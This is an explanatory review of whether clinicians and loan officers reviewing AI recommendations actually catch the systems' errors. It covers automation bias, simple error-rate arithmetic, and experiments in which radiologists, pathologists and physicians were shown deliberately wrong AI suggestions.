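# Clinicians and loan officers as a check on AI recommendations

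## What the professional decides, and how catching an error is measured

Many hospitals and lenders use software that recommends a decision but leave the final decision to a person. A radiologist reads a mammogram on which an AI system has marked a suspicious area. A mortgage underwriter reviews a loan application that the software has recommended approving. Both professionals sign off on the final decision, and employers, vendors and some laws treat that sign-off as a safeguard because the person should notice when the system is wrong and stop the error.

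The professional is the clinician, loan officer or underwriter who receives the AI's recommendation and makes or signs the decision. The client is the patient or loan applicant whom the decision affects. An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation. Overrides can correct a bad recommendation or replace a good one with a mistake, so a hospital or bank has to count both kinds to know whether the professional's review works as a safeguard.

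### Where the professional stands

Clinicians see AI advice at different points in their work, and the timing affects which errors they can catch. When the AI advises during reading, its marks or suggested diagnosis are on the screen while the clinician looks at the scan. This is quick, but the clinician never sees the case without the advice. In a second-opinion workflow, the clinician commits to a judgement, then sees the AI's suggestion and may revise. An alert system shows nothing for most patients and interrupts only when it detects a problem, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The clinician can dismiss a false alarm, but has nothing to react to when the system misses a problem. Triage software sorts cases by urgency. A clinician still reads every case, so a triage error usually causes a delay, because nobody can correct the position of an urgent scan near the bottom of the queue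 until someone opens it.

It is not fully settled whether the AI's advice should come before or after the clinician's own assessment. In the randomised trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a chatbot customised for collaboration had higher diagnostic scores than clinicians using conventional resources, by 9.9 percentage points when the AI gave the first opinion and 6.8 points when it gave the second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. These average scores do not separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong, which are the ones that matter for a safeguard.

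In lending, the software typically produces a credit score (a number that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay) or a recommendation to approve, refuse or look further. For mortgages, an automated underwriting system checks the application against a programme's rules and recommends approval or further review. A loan officer deals with the applicant and gathers the documents, and an underwriter examines the file. Depending on the lender's policy, they can approve the loan, refuse it or change its terms by reducing the amount, raising the interest rate, extending the repayment period or requiring a guarantor. An override in lending can therefore be partial, unlike a decision about whether to recall a patient for more tests.

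### Why a professional might catch an error, and why not

The best reason to expect professionals to catch errors is that they know things the system does not. A physician has examined the patient and heard that the pain began after a fall. A loan officer has soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as how credible an applicant's explanation for a missed payment sounded in an interview. Training also lets professionals spot errors, as when a radiologist recognises that a mark on an image is a smudge. And they are accountable to the client, or at least responsible for the client, which gives them a motive to check the recommendation.

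Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, counts against this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI by more than 100 experts, concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. No patient or borrower depended on the outcome, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a clinician would miss an error. The effect of effort is still worrying, because clinicians and loan officers can often accept a recommendation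 with a click but have to write a justification if they depart from it.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an AI system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are common in hospitals that use a reliable system. Time pressure may also change how severe errors are without changing how many there are, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) observed in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathology experts.

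Professionals also get little feedback. A missed cancer may surface years later at another hospital. Lenders find out when a borrower defaults, but they rarely learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A loan officer who refuses sound applicants on a score's advice may therefore never see evidence of the mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues list some proposed remedies: more accountability for the decision, accurate expectations of the system's performance, interfaces that force slower thinking, and "reliance drills" that test whether staff accept wrong output. They caution that the usefulness of training people to work with AI depends heavily on context, and that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient.

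### Commission errors, omission errors and algorithm aversion

A commission error is acting on wrong advice. Goddard's doctoral thesis, which reviews research on automation bias, describes a 2009 experiment in which physicians read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Seventeen of the 56 residents who saw an incorrect computer interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who read with no computer interpretation. A loan officer would make the same kind of error by refusing a sound applicant because of a low score when the file shows that the debt behind the score belongs to someone else with the same name.

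An omission error occurs when a professional misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to* describes a study of mammogram reading in which readers of ambiguous images took the absence of a computer prompt as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination. An underwriter makes the same error by approving an application with a forged payslip because the automated check raised no warning.

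Omission and commission errors do not have to occur together. Goddard cites an aviation study in which participants made omission errors 55% of the time and no commission errors, and two others in which commission errors were more common. A hospital that measures only how its doctors respond to false alarms therefore does not learn how they respond when the system gives no alert.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or underweight automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar clinical case, from a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. His team ran a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, yet the radiologists did no better on average with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. Such underweighting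 need not involve any dislike of machines. In lending, the typical case would be an officer who once saw a model-approved borrower default and has discounted the model's approvals ever since, although its record is better than the officer's own.

Researchers who study human-AI decisions often use other terms for the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires the person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Simply agreeing less often does not achieve this, because the professional may also reject more correct advice.

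### The arithmetic of review

Three rates are enough for a first calculation. Let e be the AI's error rate. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the professional corrects. Let w be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the professional replaces with a wrong decision. After review, two groups of errors remain: the AI's errors that slipped through, e(1 − c), and the new ones that the professional introduced, (1 − e)w. The error rate after review is their sum:

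e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w.

In 1,000 cases with e = 5%, c = 60% and w = 5%, the AI alone makes 50 errors. The professional corrects 30 of them and leaves 20, but also introduces errors in 5% of the 950 cases the AI got right, which adds 47.5. The total after review is 67.5 errors, so the professional has made the outcome worse despite catching most of the AI's mistakes. To break even at this catch rate, the professional would have to keep w down to about 3.2%.

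Both assumed rates sound respectable. The trouble is that correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the wrongful override rate. With c and w held at 60% and 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases, AI alone | Errors per 1,000 cases after review | Break-even wrongful override rate |
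|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 137.5 | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 85 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 50 | 67.5 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 53.5 | 0.6% |

With a more accurate system, the professional has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly override. In practice, greater trust in a better system would probably lower w, but it would likely lower c too.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They therefore overrode about 28% of the correct advice (the wrongful override rate, w) and caught at most 39% of the incorrect advice (the catch rate, c). Accepting everything would have made them wrong 25% of the time, but with their overrides they were wrong about 36% of the time. Richer displays of the advice made participants agree with it more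 often in general, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. So making people more sceptical tends to raise both c and w, and making them more trusting tends to lower both.

### Measuring the rates

The formula needs a catch rate, which is hard to observe because a clinician who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have been misled or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods to address this. Where participants recorded a first judgement before seeing the AI's, it keeps only the cases in which the two differed and counts how often people switched, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where no first judgement exists, it compares people who had the advice with a control group who did not. The share of the control group who disagreed with the AI shows how much disagreement the advice could have removed, and the difference between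 the groups shows how much it did remove. This second method gives an estimate for the group and cannot identify which individuals the advice swayed.

Goddard regards the "negative consultation" as the clearest measure of automation bias. In a negative consultation, the professional has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies of clinicians, and Rosbach and colleagues recorded about 7%. In one of the four, from 1999, consultation turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 6%, a net gain of six points. The percentages from the studies Goddard reviewed are not directly comparable with an assumed catch rate of 60%, because they count all cases, including the many in which the advice was fine. Results are worse when only the cases with wrong advice are counted. In a mammogram experiment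 summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the images that came with wrong advice.

### When some errors are worse than others

Clinicians and loan officers choose among more than two possible decisions, and some of their errors do more harm than others. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes two possible decisions and equal harm from every error.

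When a decision has more than two options, a professional who rejects wrong advice can still choose a wrong answer. If a model proposes an interest rate of 12%, the applicant's risk justifies 8% and the officer settles on 10%, the officer has corrected only half of the error. Studies of such decisions need to measure the size of the remaining error, because a count of overrides will overstate how well the reviewer corrects errors.

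If some errors do more harm than others, review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors. Suppose the 1,000 cases are scans, and the AI's 50 errors are 5 missed cancers and 45 false alarms. The clinician catches 60% of each kind, which leaves 2 missed cancers and 18 false alarms. Suppose also that all 47.5 wrongful overrides are recalls of healthy patients. Review then finds 3 more cancers but adds about 20 false alarms. Total errors rise from 50 to 67.5, but anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than seven false alarms should still want the review. However, if just 3 of the wrongful overrides had instead dismissed cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, review would find no additional cancers overall and would still add false alarms.

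In lending, whether the review helps can depend on whose harm counts. Suppose the AI's 50 errors are 25 loans that will default and 25 refusals of people who would have repaid. An officer again catches 60% of each, leaving 10 and 10, but is so cautious that all 47.5 wrongful overrides are refusals of sound applicants. Bad loans fall from 25 to 10, but wrongful refusals rise from 25 to 57.5. A lender who cares mainly about defaults will judge this officer a success. If a wrongful refusal counts at least half as much as a default, however, the review does more harm than good. To tell which of these officers it has, a bank needs to know how many overrides were approvals and how many were refusals, not just the override rate.

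### What the pooled studies found

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. Most studies found better overall performance with the software, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. Goddard's thesis gives the full account, covering 74 studies, most from healthcare and aviation. In it, Goddard calculated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This figure is still cited, although Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera.

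The 26% is a relative increase in wrong decisions, not the share of cases in which clinicians followed bad advice. It was pooled from only four studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. Participants who received wrong advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 instances (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the comparison groups, so the advice added roughly 12 percentage points to an already high error rate. Three of the studies concerned electrocardiograms, and the fourth had nurses checking infusion orders. All four date from 1995 to 2009 and tested text that did not interrupt the user. They are decent evidence that wrong advice does damage, but weak evidence of how much a current imaging system or chatbot would do.

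A more direct test of the safeguard is whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27.

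The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, so their overrides lowered accuracy by four points compared with the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, professional review helps most where the professional is at least as accurate as the AI, and helps less at an institution that bought the system because it was more accurate than its staff.

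This finding warrants some caution. Many participants were crowdworkers or students, and the results varied enormously between experiments. Also, where the law or medical ethics rules out leaving the decision to software, the relevant comparison is with the professional working alone, and the professional and software together do well by that comparison.

Newer reviews have found much the same for generative AI, systems that produce text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and screen papers and extract data from 420 of them, almost none of which were in the 2024 review. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results were used to estimate the shortfall, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and the human checks on the agents'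 work were small. Unlike in the 2024 review, explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, though other features of those experiments may explain this. Results also tended to be better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than it did. Documentation quality improved with AI assistance, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and ask for trials in real clinical workflows that prioritize measures of error and safety.

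## Radiologists and pathologists shown wrong suggestions

A direct way to measure how often professionals catch bad advice is to plant errors in it and count how many they correct. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, using suggestions that the researchers controlled but presented as coming from an AI. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

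| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is nearly a catch rate, because a radiologist who receives a wrong category can only be right by choosing a different one. Inexperienced radiologists corrected two or three of the 12 errors, and very experienced ones corrected five or six. These figures may slightly understate how often radiologists noticed errors, because a radiologist could reject the suggested BI-RADS category and still choose another wrong one. Some of the mistakes may also have been harmless, if the chosen and correct categories would have led to the same follow-up.

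Inexperienced radiologists also overrode about 20% of the correct suggestions, and very experienced ones about 18%. Over the 40 images, an inexperienced radiologist would make roughly 15 wrong ratings and a very experienced one between 11 and 12. Accepting every suggestion would have produced 12. Although the purported AI was wrong 30% of the time, only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly.

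### How far the result carries over to a clinic

The system gave the wrong category for 30% of images, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. The measured catch rate is probably too high as a result, since radiologists who keep seeing bad suggestions have good reason to become suspicious. The 10 correct suggestions at the start would have made them less suspicious, but a good product builds up a much longer record than that. Radiologists might therefore catch a smaller share of a real product's errors, though patients could still be better off because there would be far fewer errors to catch.

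Experiments may also overstate how often radiologists catch errors because planted errors can fall on easy images. Real systems tend to fail on difficult images, where the radiologist is also likely to struggle.

The artificial setting could have biased the measured catch rate in either direction. The mammograms were several years old and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings, so the radiologists may have checked less carefully than they would at work, which would make the rate too low. They may also have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers would score their answers. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows that average reading times fell as the experiment went on. That could reflect growing trust in the suggestions or familiarity with the software.

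The sample was small, so the measured catch rate could be too high or too low. The reported spread between individual radiologists gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 34% to 57% for the five very experienced ones and 10% to 29% for the 11 inexperienced ones. The difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but 45.5% is an imprecise estimate of the catch rate for very experienced radiologists.

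The radiologists never read the images without advice, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not measure the damage done by wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the 79.7%, and some radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 images without any advice.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label, so the experiment does not show that radiologists defer more to machines than to people.

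### A commercial product's own mistakes

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) includes readings without advice and errors that a real product made by itself, both of which the Dratsch experiment lacked. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme in England, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marks suspicious regions and scores them out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 false alarms.

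When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39%. These misses are omission errors, and this time the comparison does show that readers did worse with the software, because the same readers had found most of the same cancers without it six weeks earlier.

With false alarms, by contrast, specificity (the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software's false marks on the screen. The catch rate was thus 39% for both kinds of error, but that figure alone doesn't show that the readers had become much worse than unaided on the software's misses and better on its false alarms.

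False alarms may have improved specificity because a low score is reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report on the study, shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software had placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall when they read it unaided, but only two did so with the software. Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together.

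Eye-tracking provides some evidence that the software changed how readers searched. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Taib and colleagues saw changes in visual search only when the software was wrong. However, the differences are too small to explain a 32-point loss of sensitivity on their own.

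Diagnostic Imaging is too reassuring when it describes false marks as a comparatively low risk to radiologists' judgement. With the software, the readers still wrongly recalled most of the healthy women in these 14 cases, a specificity of 39%. They had done even worse without it because the cases were hard.

These results don't show that such products make radiologists worse overall, since the test set had errors in 28 of 60 cases. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes a test of an approved product on 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. Radiologists' average accuracy was higher with the AI than without it.

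### How often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement

Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathology experts, which found the 7% rate of negative consultations mentioned earlier, shows how advice can improve average performance while still introducing errors. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 small tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

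Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI, an object detector that finds and labels individual cells. They trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and applied it to images from that collection and two others. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the participants faced genuine mistakes.

With the AI, the average error in estimates of the tumour percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories often need to know whether the percentage is above a threshold, because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with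 a wrong one in 38.

The 7% figure is 38 divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the advice was right or the first judgement was already wrong. Like the rates in the studies Goddard reviewed, it is therefore much lower than the chance that wrong advice will overturn a correct judgement. For example, if a quarter of the estimates had combined a correct first judgement with wrong advice, participants would have abandoned their correct judgement in 38 of 140 cases, or 27%.

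AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a newer mammogram experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers used a real AI's output but secretly shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own judgement first, they abandoned a correct one for the altered advice in 33.9%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 7% because it covers only the altered cases. Assuming the researchers split the readings evenly, it is equivalent to about 10% of all the cases read in that order.

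Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice seems to have done little to protect these radiologists from wrong suggestions. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI had used were associated with roughly half as many biased decisions, but a test with six readers is weak evidence for recommending them.

#### Time pressure and confidence

In the pathology study, participants made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The switches made with the countdown were further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to participants relying more on the AI under time pressure. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the participant's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.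 Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out an effect on how often harmful switches occur, and a ten-second timer does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long queue of slides.

Participants who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence also rose with the AI, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. It is unclear whether feeling sure led people to follow the advice or agreeing with it made them feel sure. Either way, a pathologist's confidence in a decision made with the AI is not good evidence that they have checked it.

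### Whether experience protects

In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. They were also much less likely to follow the purported AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to needless follow-up. In the Milan experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed altered advice in 41.7% of the cases where they saw it first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people. In the pathology study, reliance on the AI also fell with professional experience, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up through four experience bands.

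So experienced professionals are less influenced by the advice, but they don't necessarily get more out of the AI, because someone who gives all advice less weight also loses some of the benefit when the advice is good. This may be why a secondary analysis of data from a chest X-ray experiment found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) attributes that analysis to Yu and colleagues. It also cites a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

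Good readers also make more correct judgements that a wrong suggestion can overturn. Roy and colleagues summarise a study of older computer-aided detection software in which the prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. The NHS readers who missed many cancers when working with the Lunit software were also experienced. A hospital that relies on senior staff to catch the AI's errors can expect them to catch more than trainees do, but it still needs to measure how many they miss.

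### How a radiologist should combine two opinions

Pranav Rajpurkar described the chest X-ray experiment in the talk mentioned earlier, where he said the radiologists failed to improve because they gave the AI too little weight. He wrote the paper with Agarwal and colleagues, who first released it in 2023 and revised it in August 2026. In the latest version, they report that the radiologists also made a second mistake, which explains why the AI sometimes made them worse.

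The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier released in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several abnormalities from the image alone. Agarwal and colleagues gave the radiologists either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They scored the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

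Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's probabilities had no significant effect on average error, even though the radiologists moved their answers towards them. The probabilities helped when they indicated that an abnormality was very unlikely, but made the radiologists do worse when they were in the middle of the range.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose one patient in eight has an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 7. The AI gives this patient a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, which triples the initial odds. From the X-ray alone, the radiologist had put the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist should triple those odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

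The calculation changes if the radiologist and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account and should now ask whether the AI's number is higher or lower than usual for such a shadow. If the AI usually gives 60% for shadows like this, its 30% is reassuring, and the radiologist should lower their own estimate from 20%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent will raise it instead.

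Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' behaviour with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio, which was 3 in the independent case above, is the number by which the AI's output should multiply the odds. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for any overlap with what they already know. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they ignored the overlap. With these weights, the radiologist in the example goes from 20% to about 28%, which is too low if the evidence is independent but too high if the AI's number should have lowered their estimate.

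Underweighting alone cannot explain why the AI made some answers worse. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their answer in the right direction, but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can lead them to adjust it in the wrong direction, or too far in the right one.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this by sorting the cases by the predicted effect of ignoring the overlap. They measured the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.22. In the 25% of cases where the AI should still have helped, the gap shrank by 0.095. In the 23% where it should have pushed radiologists the wrong way, the gap grew by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, where the theory makes no firm prediction, it grew by 0.032. Weighted by group size, these changes almost cancel out, so the average effect was close to zero despite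 substantial help in some cases and harm in others.

The explanation calls for caution because Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The analysis also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the AI capture everything relevant that the radiologist and the AI both took from the X-ray. Radiologists also varied, and 48% of them improved with the AI. The finding that uncertain predictions made answers worse is firmer, because it comes from comparing readings with and without the AI and does not depend on the formula.

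These results are compatible with the Dratsch experiment, because people can underuse an AI on the whole and still follow it in the cases where they shouldn't. Agarwal's radiologists gave good advice too little weight. Dratsch's followed bad advice too readily, but they also replaced about a fifth of the correct suggestions with wrong ratings. The form of the advice may also help explain the difference. A reader given a single category is likely to accept or reject it, while a reader given a probability can adjust their judgement by any amount.

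All of these experiments used image software or made-up suggestions, and CheXpert is several years old. A newer model would have a different error rate, but radiologists would still need to work out how much of its evidence they had already counted.

### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

Radiologists do not combine the evidence correctly, so the AI's output can make their readings worse, and showing it to them on every case may not be the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide the work. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI.

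A radiologist using the AI was rarely the best choice, compared with the AI alone or a radiologist alone. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists improved with its help but still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its output. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

The best division of cases between AI and radiologists depends on how harmful a missed case is. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything, the most accurate division would reduce the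 harm from errors and save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

This argument is about how radiologists behave now. Agarwal and colleagues say that many more cases should go to radiologists working with the AI if training could teach them to combine the evidence properly. Their calculation considers one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist who opens a chest X-ray to check for a cloudy lung may notice a broken rib. Radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the easy cases may also start reading the rest differently.

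The plan's biggest weakness as a safeguard is that, by design, nobody reviews the cases assigned to the AI alone. Errors in those cases go uncaught, so the plan's safety depends on how accurate the AI is when it is confident. CheXpert was tested on patients from a single health system, and a hospital elsewhere would have to check that the AI's confident predictions hold for its own patients before it stopped having radiologists read those cases. The pathology detector, for example, made substantial errors on about half of the study images, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to differences between the collections the images came from.

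## Physicians given flawed ChatGPT advice

Image software gives a radiologist a mark, a category or a probability. A chatbot writes out a diagnosis with reasons that a physician can check against the patient's history, so its errors might be easier to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of what happens when the written advice is wrong. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

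Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult conventional reference sources and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the recommendations as ChatGPT produced them. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which carries the same record, calls them "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a language model presents as fact. The researchers introduced these errors on purpose, so they were imitations of hallucinations.

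Three reviewers marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians gave the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

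The diagnostic score also covers the physician's other candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the proposed next steps, but the top diagnosis carries the most weight. According to MedPath, the correct one earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative 9, while most other items earned 1. The original plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points. Physicians who accepted the wrong disease lost far more points under the later scheme, so the 14-point gap mostly reflects wrong diagnoses and is weak evidence about the rest of the physicians' reasoning.

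### What the average hides

The flawed-advice group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If these physicians did as well on those three cases as the other group did overall, the entire gap between the groups came from the three cases with flawed advice, where it was twice the six-case average. The last column of this table is an inference based on that assumption, because the abstract reports only averages over all six cases.

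| | Error-free advice, all six cases | Flawed advice, all six cases | Flawed advice, the three flawed cases (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | about 62% |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | about 62% |

On the adjusted figures, the loss on flawed cases would be about 28 points for the diagnostic score and 37 for the top diagnosis. The true loss was smaller if noticing an error made physicians distrust the sound recommendations too, and larger if it made them more careful and improved their performance on the sound cases. The three flawed cases may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

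Scores varied more with flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points) than with error-free advice (19.7 points). This is consistent with physicians losing many points on some cases rather than a few on every case.

Physicians also didn't have to read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. Those who didn't read the advice couldn't be misled by it, so the loss was probably larger among those who did. If the other 30% did as well on the flawed cases as the error-free group did overall (90.5%), the physicians who consulted ChatGPT gave the correct top diagnosis in only about half of the flawed cases. The true figure is likely higher, since physicians with no advice would probably have scored below 90.5%.

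These results come from 22 physicians per group and three flawed recommendations. The confidence interval makes it fairly certain that there was a loss, but the size of the loss is much less certain because three other errors could have been far easier or harder to spot.

### Bad advice, or the loss of good advice

The registered design gave both groups access to ChatGPT, so physicians who received flawed advice were compared with physicians who received good advice. The 14-point gap in accuracy therefore reflects both the physicians being misled by the errors and their missing the help that a correct recommendation would have given them. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a summary of a talk, instead describes the gap as a drop relative to unassisted physicians.

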